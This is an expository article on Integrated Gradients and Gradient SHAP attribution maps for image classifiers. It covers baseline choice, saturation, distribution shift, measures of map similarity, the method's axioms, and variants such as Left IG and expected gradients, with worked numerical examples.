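# Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on images that differ from the training data

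## Attribution maps, reference images and distribution shift

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP explain the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Both score each pixel's contribution to the output by comparing the picture with one or more reference images. Integrated Gradients uses a single chosen reference, often plain black, while Gradient SHAP averages over many. Engineers and doctors use the scores to check what a classifier relies on, for instance whether one that reads chest X-rays responds to the disease or to a chest tube that tends to accompany it. This check matters most on pictures unlike the training data, because classifiers often fail on them. However, the explanation may also be unreliable on these pictures, because it is computed from the same classifier.

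### From output score to attribution map

To a classifier, a colour photograph is a long list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. From these the network computes one raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities:

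$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

An explanation can target a class's raw score or its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores rather than probabilities to generate images typical of a class.

The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels is another list of 150,528 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when the matching pixel value increases slightly and all the others stay fixed. For a linear classifier, $S_c = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$, which is the same for every image, but in a deep network it differs from image to image. There it describes the score only for images very close to the one given. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient as an image by taking absolute values and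 keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

That display is an early attribution map, an array that scores each pixel of an image for its contribution to one chosen output of a model. The map depends on which output is chosen, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and a different map for "cat". *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the chosen class can also be a wrong one, to find out what led the network towards it.

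### Saturation and the need for a baseline

The gradient at an image can be zero even for an input that affects the output. For example, the output of the single-input model $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and the input gets no credit. But the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0, so the input accounts for the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients under its present axioms, uses this function as its example, written as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common network component that replaces negative numbers with 0. Integrated Gradients solves the problem by adding up the gradients along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the total is 1, which equals the increase in the output.

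Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it also occurs in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal intensity while recording the output of a 22-layer network. The probability of the top class flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them at about a fifth of full intensity. The raw scores flattened too, so the softmax is not the only cause.

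In one example, the network recognised a reflex camera in a photograph with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of that area raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the network did not need those pixels. In dimmed versions of the photograph, where the network's output was still rising with brightness, the large gradients fell on the camera.

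The starting point in both the toy function and the dimmed photographs is called the baseline. It is the reference input, an image in the case of photographs, against which a method computes an attribution. In the toy example, a baseline of 0 gives the input a credit of 1, while a baseline of 1.5 gives it none, because $f(1.5)$ and $f(2)$ are equal. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a study needs to state its baseline to specify what it measured. Black is a natural choice for photographs because it represents the absence of any object, and the network in the camera example gives a black image a probability near 0 for the class in question. Gradient SHAP avoids relying on a single baseline by drawing baselines at random from a collection called the background set, but someone still has to choose that collection.

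### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training images and the one that produced the test images. There is no standard way to classify these shifts. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates semantic shift, in which new categories appear, from covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but other features of the images change. A finer division into four types is more useful for attribution maps.

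An image is corrupted when it shows a familiar kind of scene but has degraded, as when a photograph of a dog taken in poor light comes out grainy. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test for corruption by applying 15 types of damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet pictures. The types include noise, several sorts of blur, snow, fog and the blocky traces of JPEG compression. Real corruptions often occur together, and some do in this test too, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs. A noisy picture is therefore also slightly compressed.

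An image from a new domain can be free of defects and still differ from the training data. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue, in which a classifier has to find tumours. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) train on Camelyon17 slides from some hospitals and test on slides from another. The disease is the same, but hospitals differ in how they collect and stain samples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists traces of staining among the features that can work in training and then mislead the classifier.

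An image may also belong to a class that was absent from the training data. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a picture of a bicycle, the softmax will still assign "cat" and "dog" probabilities that sum to 1, and an attribution map can still be computed for "dog". The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that a model should make no prediction in such a case. The map may help to explain why the network classified the bicycle as a dog, but it can't show where a dog is, because the image doesn't contain one.

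The remaining kind of shift concerns a single feature, which is either new at test time or has lost its link with the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, laid the same translucent watermark over 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures and trained networks to tell the animals apart. They measured AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so 0.5 is guessing. The networks reached 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 when half the pictures of each animal carried the watermark and it no longer helped to identify the animal. The watermark did far less harm to networks that had never seen it in training, which scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 on the half-watermarked ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025)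 separates the two situations using coloured shapes. A classifier can learn a link between shape and colour that later fails if every heart in training is blue, whereas blue is unfamiliar if no training image is blue.

These kinds of shift overlap in practice, but they differ in what a researcher can measure. One can compute maps for a noisy or watermarked picture and its clean original, then compare them pixel by pixel. This is impossible for a slide from a new hospital or for the bicycle, because neither has a matching original. Experiments on attribution maps therefore mostly use artificial changes, and it is unclear how far their results apply to other shifts. Koh and colleagues note that networks robust to corruption can still fail on shifts between data sets. Their finding concerns accuracy, but it would be surprising if results on attribution maps carried over more reliably.

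### Measuring how far two maps differ

Studies that compare maps mostly use some combination of three measures. Structural similarity, or SSIM, scores how alike two maps look in local brightness, contrast and pattern. It slides a small window across both maps and computes, at each position,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_A m_B + \delta}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + \delta} \times \frac{2 v_{AB} + \varepsilon}{v_A + v_B + \varepsilon}$$

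where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean values of maps A and B inside the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, $v_{AB}$ their covariance, and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ small constants that keep the divisions stable. The first fraction compares brightness, the second contrast and pattern. The average over all positions is the result, and identical maps score 1. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, a benchmark that includes both Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the window is 11 by 11 pixels and each map first gets stretched to run from 0 to 1. The formula has a side effect: two windows that are equally blank also score 1, so maps with large empty areas can look similar whatever happens in the rest.

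Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, ignores appearance and asks whether two maps order the pixels alike. It runs from −1, for reversed order, to 1, and 0 means no relation. Two maps of four pixels each show how it works:

| Pixel | Score in map A | Rank in A | Score in map B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.30 | 2 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 0.15 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
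| Bottom right | 0.05 | 4 | 0.08 | 4 |

The rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. If there are no ties, the rank correlation across $n$ pixels is 1 minus six times that sum divided by $n(n^2 - 1)$, which here is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar add 1 to the correlation and halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1, which would turn this 0.8 into 0.9. On their scale, 0.5 means no relation, and 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only 0.2.

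Top-k overlap compares only the highest scores. It is the number of pixels in the top $k$ of both maps, divided by the number in the top $k$ of at least one. With $k = 2$, the selected pixels are the top left and top right in map A, and the top left and bottom left in map B. The maps share one pixel out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. With $k = 1$, the top left pixel is selected in both maps, so the overlap is 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar set $k$ to 100 and count each colour value separately, so they compare 100 entries out of 150,528. Even an overlap of 0.05 then means that the two maps share nine or ten of their top 100 entries, far more than chance would give.

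Measures of similarity between attribution maps can disagree badly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed maps for small images of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. For Integrated Gradients, the two networks' maps had an average SSIM of 0.69 but a rank correlation of about 0. Someone comparing the maps by eye might have mistaken the digit network's map for a good explanation of the clothing image. The black backgrounds probably account for some of the similarity.

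All three measures also compare maps position by position. If a dog moves twenty pixels to the right and the map correctly moves with it, the scores drop unless the researcher realigns the maps first.

### Why a map changes

Suppose fog covers the lower half of a dog photograph and the attribution map changes. The network may now rely on the ears because the fog hides the legs. If so, the map changed because the model uses different pixels, and a good attribution method should show that change.

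Fog may also change the network's prediction from "dog" to "wolf". Explaining the top class in each picture then means comparing a map for "dog" with a map for "wolf", and those would differ even on a single photograph. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore score only pairs of pictures with the same predicted class. They report that without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs in some conditions would involve a changed prediction. However, the filter keeps a pair even if the probability of "dog" has fallen from 0.95 to 0.40, as long as "dog" still comes first. It also discards the pictures on which the shift did the most damage, which may be the ones a user most wants explained. An alternative is to explain "dog" in both pictures, whatever the network predicts.

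An attribution map may also change because the method is unstable, even if the network works much as before. Gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical images even when the output barely changes, and a method that draws its baselines at random can give two different maps for the same image. Stability, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes, is therefore easy to measure but hard to interpret. It also does not guarantee faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the output depends on, since a method that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable.

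It is hard to tell a change in the model's reliance on pixels from a fault in the attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that no analysis with a single method can do this, and calls for checks across several. That seems right, but comparing Integrated Gradients with Gradient SHAP is a weak check, because both add up gradients of the same network and could easily go wrong together. Blacking out pixels, as in the camera example, tests the network directly. But a photograph with black patches is itself unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that such images are often unnatural. When they wrote *Axiomatic Attribution*, they had found no empirical test that could distinguish the effects of altered data from those of a faulty model or a faulty method.

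A partial solution is to design the training data so that researchers know which part of the image the network probably relies on. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in their training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of test backgrounds that contained no animal, so they had good reason to expect high attribution scores on the background before computing any maps. This does not prove that the network ignores the animal when one is present.

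## Integrated Gradients and its single baseline

For want of a reliable experimental test, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan worked from axioms, meaning properties that any sound method ought to have, and arrived at Integrated Gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let $F$ be the chosen output of the network, $x$ the image and $x'$ the baseline. Each colour value $i$ of each pixel then gets the score

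$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the photograph fades in from black. A score is the average gradient along this line (the integral) multiplied by the distance that the colour value travels (the factor in front).

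### Computing a map

In practice a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of points, $m$:

1. Choose the output $F$, for instance the raw score for "dog", and a baseline of the same size as the image.
2. Make $m$ blends of the two, $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Run each blend through the network and take the gradient of $F$.
4. Average the $m$ gradients.
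5. Multiply the average, entry by entry, by the image minus the baseline.
6. Add up all the scores and check that the total is close to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the totals within 5% of each other, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the totals disagree, more steps are needed. The check covers only the total, so it can miss errors in individual pixels that cancel out.

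Suppose the function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the input is $(2, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1)$. At position $\alpha$ the path is at $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, so the gradient there is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$, and its average over the path is $(\tfrac12, 1)$. Multiplying this average by the distances from the baseline, 2 and 1, gives the scores $(1, 1)$. They sum to 2, which is $f(2, 1) - f(0, 0)$. Multiplying the gradient at the input alone, $(1, 2)$, by the input would instead give $(2, 2)$, which sums to 4, twice the output.

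The same example shows the effect of too few steps. With $m = 4$, the average of $\alpha$ is 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the scores are $(1.25, 1.25)$, which total 2.5 instead of 2. With $m$ steps the total is $2(1 + 1/m)$, so the error falls to 5% at 20 steps and 1% at 100.

The function itself does not require an equal split. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to divide a total among features. It is obvious which feature to credit for a term that contains only one, but not for a product such as $x_1 x_2$. With a baseline of zero, IG divides a product among its features in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $x_1^{100} x_2$, where $x_1$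 gets 100/101 of the output and $x_2$ gets 1/101, which they find equitable. The Shapley value, another way of dividing a total, would give each input half.

### The axioms and why the method meets them

Completeness requires the scores to sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. As the photograph fades in from the baseline, each small step moves every colour value a little, and each movement changes the output by roughly its size times the gradient for that colour value. Adding these effects over all colour values gives the change in output for the step, and adding over all steps gives the total change from baseline to image. IG adds the same effects over the steps first, which gives a score for each colour value, so the scores sum to the same total.

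This argument needs a stronger condition on $F$ than the original paper's, which required only that $F$ be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This function meets the condition and climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so completeness fails. They prove completeness for functions with a limit on their steepness, which include common networks, provided that the path does not run along a kink. This can happen even with a simple function such as $\max(x_1, x_2)$. On the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the two inputs are always equal, so the gradient does not exist anywhere on the path and IG is undefined.

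Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the image and the baseline differ in only one colour value and their outputs differ, that colour value must get a nonzero score. IG satisfies this because the unchanged colour values score 0, so the one that changed gets the whole difference in output. The plain gradient does not, as in the earlier example of the saturated function $\min(x, 1)$. Second, any input that $F$ does not depend on must score 0, a requirement that later papers often call "dummy". IG satisfies this too because the gradient for such an input is 0 everywhere, so its average is also 0.

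Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same map, however different their wiring. *Axiomatic Attribution* tests this on the pair

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

at the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Both outputs stay at 0 for the first half of the path and then rise to 1, with gradient $(1, -1)$. The scores are therefore 1.5 and −0.5 for either network. IG complies in general because it uses only gradients with respect to the input, and these depend on the function rather than the wiring. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, gave $f$ and $g$ different scores.

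Linearity requires that if a system averages the outputs of two networks, its map is the average of their two maps. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because taking gradients and integrating are both linear operations. For the same reason, the map for "dog score minus cat score" is the dog map minus the cat map. Maps for raw scores can't be combined this way to get the map for a probability, because the softmax is not linear.

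The symmetry axiom applies to two inputs if swapping them never changes the output. If they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because the two values stay equal along the straight line from baseline to image, so their gradients are equal too. The axiom does not apply to the worked example above, because the two inputs there had different values, 2 and 1.

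### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

In 1974, four decades before IG, the economists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed the same formula for dividing the cost of a shared facility, such as a water supply used by several towns. If $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting the towns' demands $x$, their method scales all demands up together from zero to their actual level, averages each town's marginal cost along the way, and charges the town that average for every unit it uses. This is IG with a baseline of zero, with pixels in place of towns and the network's output in place of the cost.

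The cost-sharing literature also offers the Shapley-Shubik rule, the form of the Shapley value mentioned above. It switches inputs one at a time from their baseline value to their actual value, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. The two rules can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the entire path. Under Shapley-Shubik, the output rises only at the second switch, whichever input that is, so each input gets half the credit. *Axiomatic Attribution* says that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Its stronger objections are practical: an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial possible orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The half-switched images may also look unlike anything in the training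 data.

The claim that IG is unique had two parts. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method integrates gradients as IG does, but may take a different route from baseline to image, for instance by brightening the left half first. The second was that IG's straight line is the only route that satisfies symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem's assumptions do not carry over from cost sharing to image models. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but brightening a pixel can lower a model's score for "dog", and negative attributions are common.

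Their counterexample again uses $x_1 x_2$, this time at $(1, 0)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, where the output is 0 at both ends. The path goes from $(0, 0)$ up to $(0, 1)$, across to $(1, 1)$ and down to $(1, 0)$. On the way up, the output stays at 0 because $x_1$ is 0. On the way across, it rises to 1 as $x_1$ changes, so $x_1$ scores 1. On the way down, it falls back to 0 as $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ scores −1. The scores $(1, -1)$ sum to 0, as completeness requires, and the method meets the other three axioms too. A path is monotone if each input only ever moves towards its final value. Since $x_1 x_2$ never falls on a monotone path here, no such path can give a negative score, and no average over them could produce $(1, -1)$.

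Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls along any direct route from baseline to image. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over direct routes. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max components as long as the routes mostly avoid the kinks. These methods include IG, which uses a single route, and Shapley-Shubik, which averages over the routes that change one input at a time, in every possible order. It is still unknown whether every method that satisfies only the original four axioms is an average over routes, including indirect ones.

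Lerma and Lucas found a separate flaw in the symmetry claim. The axiom applies only when two inputs have the same starting value and the same final value. They construct a rule that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in the others, and it satisfies the axiom. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that changing units not change the scores. A model that takes temperatures should give the same attributions in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Similarly, an image should get the same attributions whether brightness runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, provided that the baseline and the model change units too. If every input differs from its baseline value, the axiom lets us rescale the problem so that the baseline is all zeros and the image all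 ones. All inputs then share the same starting and ending values, so symmetry requires the path to be the straight diagonal. Among methods that use a single direct route, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

Another of their results assumes no path and instead uses an axiom called symmetric monotonicity. If the output responds at least as strongly to pixel A as to pixel B everywhere between baseline and image, then A's score per unit of brightness change must be at least as high as B's. IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy, at least for smooth functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each such characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. That seems too strong for this result, which covers all methods that compare an image with a baseline. However, like all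 the others, it does fix the baseline.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method, and expect that other reasonable properties would rule IG out.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms govern how to divide the difference between two outputs, but they don't specify which baseline to use. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ changes the scores from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$, even though the output at the baseline is still 0 and the total is still 2. Both results satisfy every axiom. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once the path is fixed, a short list of axioms forces the averaging formula, so only the choice of path remains.

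*Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores account for the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. The baseline should also lack any signal. One can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but a map computed from that baseline could show traces of the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both meet these requirements. The paper prefers black because it may display edges more cleanly, but that doesn't establish that black gives the more faithful map.

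The choice of baseline matters because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives any colour value equal to its baseline value an attribution of exactly 0, however the network uses it. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a blackbird, whose black plumage gets an attribution of 0 with a black baseline even if the network uses the plumage to identify the bird. A two-pixel model gives an extreme example. Let $x_1$ be a pixel on the bird and $x_2$ a pixel of sky, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The model detects a dark bird against a bright sky by computing $f = (1 - x_1)x_2$. For the photograph, $(0, 1)$, the model outputs 1.

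| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of bird pixel | Score of sky pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model outputs 0 on both baselines, and both sets of scores sum to 1. The sky gets all the credit with the black baseline and the bird gets it all with the white one, although the model needs both. Both maps are computed correctly. Only the sky pixel changes between the black baseline and the photograph, so it accounts for the entire rise in output. It would be wrong to conclude from this map that the model ignores the bird.

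The axioms also require the zero scores for black plumage. Symmetric monotonicity states this requirement explicitly, and for smooth functions it follows by continuity from completeness, dummy, linearity and the monotonicity condition.

For the same average gradient, a value's score is proportional to its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel at brightness 0.1 therefore gets a ninth of the score of one at 0.9. In a pure red pixel, only the red value can get a nonzero score, since the green and blue values are already 0.

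An "all-zero" baseline can be grey rather than black. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images before passing an image to the network, so zero represents a middling grey, and greyish pixels get the blank scores. If a study reports a "zero baseline" without describing how it prepared the images, readers can't tell which colour the baseline was. Averaging over several baselines, as Gradient SHAP does, reduces the problem of blank scores because a pixel seldom matches all of them.

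### Flat stretches of the path

IG includes the gradients from before saturation, but it also includes those from after it. Suppose that the output is flat over the last 70% of the path, and that two pixels each brighten by 1 over the whole path. If the gradient over the flat stretch is +5 for one pixel and −5 for the other, their effects on the output cancel, but that stretch adds +3.5 to one pixel's score and −3.5 to the other's. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it allows canceling contributions of any size.

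Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much saturation matters. They used IG to explain the raw score of the labelled class for 2,500 ImageNet photographs on three networks, with a zero baseline (grey in their illustration) and 200 steps. For each photograph, they found the point on the path where the output first reached 90% of its total rise and computed separate maps for the stretches before and after it. The two maps add up to the ordinary IG map. The table compares their sizes, measured as the square root of the sum of squared scores. It also gives cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps proportional to each other and 0 for unrelated ones.

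| Network | Position of the 90% point (0 to 1) | Size of late map divided by early map | Similarity of full map to early map | Similarity of full map to late map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the scores in the late map sum to only a tenth of the change in output, but the late map is about twice as large as the early one and resembles the full map more closely. Gradients are smaller in the flat stretch than in the steep one, but they do not vanish, and the flat stretch is long. With the dividing point moved to 99% of the rise, the late map was still 1.57 times as large as the early one for Inception-v3, but it was no longer larger for VGG-19.

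The size of the problem also depends on whether one explains the class probability or the raw score. The gradient of a class probability $P$ contains the factor $P(1 - P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. Explaining the probability can therefore reduce the flat stretch's contribution to the attribution once the network is nearly certain. *Axiomatic Attribution* defines $F$ as an output between 0 and 1, while Miglani and colleagues used raw scores, so the two can give different maps for the same network, image and baseline.

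Miglani and colleagues proposed keeping only the early map, which they call Left IG. To test faithfulness, they set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for Left IG, 0.25 for ordinary IG and 0.16 for the late map alone, and the order was the same for the other networks. Left IG also changed less under slight noise. The gains over ordinary IG are modest, considering how much of the map Left IG discards.

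Left IG also explains the output for a different image. A substitution in the integral shows that it equals ordinary IG for the blended image at the 90% point, which with Inception-v3 is on average only 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph. It is reasonable to prefer this map if the network's output has essentially settled by then. But the map cannot show how the network responds to the full photograph, including any effects after the 90% point that cancel each other out.

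Left IG is an abrupt version of a more general method, which multiplies the gradient at each position by a weight $g(\alpha)$. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) introduced this method with smooth weights. The weights can also favour positions closer to the image. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over baselines drawn from the line between the original baseline and the image, which is equivalent to using weights that never decrease towards the image. If the baselines are drawn uniformly, $g(\alpha) = \alpha$, and the scores then sum to the output for the image minus the average output along the path. For a network whose output flattens early, this sum is small, and the weights emphasise the later gradients that Left IG discards.

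Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, let the network's output set the weights. They multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point on the path, so flat stretches count for nothing. They compared methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 steps and a black baseline for IG, Left IG and their own method. One test deletes pixels from the highest score down by blacking them out, and the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Another inserts pixels into a blurred copy in the same order, and a large area is good. On ResNet-101, the figures were:

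| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.181 | 0.498 |
| Left IG | 0.148 | 0.535 |
| Guided IG | 0.155 | 0.547 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.108 | 0.592 |

Guided IG, from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), replaces the straight-line path with one that adapts to the network. The lead of Integrated Decision Gradients comes partly from a second technique, which places more of the 50 steps where the output changes fastest. In a separate comparison on the same network, re-weighting with evenly spaced steps improved the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135, and adding uneven spacing improved it further to 0.110.

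Walker and colleagues' method breaks completeness, although they argue that it keeps IG's axioms as long as the output never falls along the path. For $f(x) = 10x$ at $x = 1$ with baseline 0, the gradient is 10 and the output changes at a rate of 10, so the score is 10 × 10 = 100, while the output rises by only 10. The method also breaks linearity, since doubling the output would quadruple the score. The maps may still rank pixels well, but their values no longer add up to the change in the network's output.

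A method can exclude flat stretches and still satisfy completeness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide the change in output at each step among the pixels, in shares that sum to 1, so a step with no change in output adds nothing. One member, Important Direction Gradient Integration, makes each pixel's share proportional to its squared gradient. For the blackbird model with a black baseline, this rule gives the bird pixel 0.21 and the sky pixel 0.79. The bird pixel's attribution is no longer zero, but it is a share of a rise in output that took place while the pixel's own value stayed at 0.

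Deletion scores cannot show which treatment of the bird is better. Blacking out pixels does not change those that are already black, so the test cannot detect whether the black plumage mattered.

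## Gradient SHAP and its set of baselines

The blackbird pixel scored 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white one. Expected gradients averages the IG maps from several baselines instead of using only one. If black and white count equally, the bird pixel and the sky pixel each score 0.5, which is sensible for a model that needs both. But with nine black images and one white image, the bird pixel would score 0.1 and the sky pixel 0.9, so the scores depend on which baselines are in the set and how often each occurs. Gradient SHAP estimates the average by drawing baselines at random from this background set.

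### Averaging over baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define expected gradients as

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x, x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $D$ is the distribution of baselines and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The first expression averages complete IG maps. The second replaces the integral along each line with an average over random positions on it, so that a single average covers both the baseline and the position.

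Erion and colleagues take $D$ to be the training data. They argue that in many fields no single input represents a lack of information. Averaging over the training images instead represents an unknown pixel value by the range of values the pixel takes in the data.

For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, let the background set be $\{(0, 0), (1, 1)\}$. The path from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$ passes through the points $(1 + \alpha, 1)$, where the gradient is $(1, 1 + \alpha)$.

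| Baseline | Average gradient on the path | Distance to the input | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Mean of the two | | | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |

The output is 2 for the input, 0 for one baseline and 1 for the other. Completeness here means that the scores sum to the output minus the mean baseline output, $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. Expected gradients also keeps implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and symmetry.

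The second input equals its value in the baseline $(1, 1)$ and scores 0 against it, but the other baseline brings its average score to 0.5. Averaging reduces the blank scores in this way, although it does not always remove them. In a linear model the gradient is the same weight $w_i$ everywhere, so the average score is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its mean over the background set. This equals the IG score with the average background image as the baseline, so a pixel of average brightness scores 0. In a deep network the gradient changes from path to path, so such a pixel can get a nonzero score, but darker and brighter baselines still move the score in opposite directions.

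Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks that used synthetic data with correlated features. Each benchmark kept or removed the features that a method ranked highest and measured the effect on the model. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of them, mostly by small margins. A typical pair of scores was 3.73 against 3.67, while plain gradients scored 0.10. Their reported p-value of 0.00007 treats 18 variants of one test as independent. The data were also not images, and the main text does not specify IG's baseline, so the result is weak evidence about photographs.

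### The sampling procedure

Computing the exact average takes many gradients, for example 2,500 per map for a background set of 50 images with 50 steps each. Erion and colleagues needed a much faster method because they wanted to compute attributions during training and penalise the network for undesirable ones, such as those with large differences between neighbouring pixels. They found that one random draw per image at each training step was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps. For the maps they displayed, they used 100 draws.

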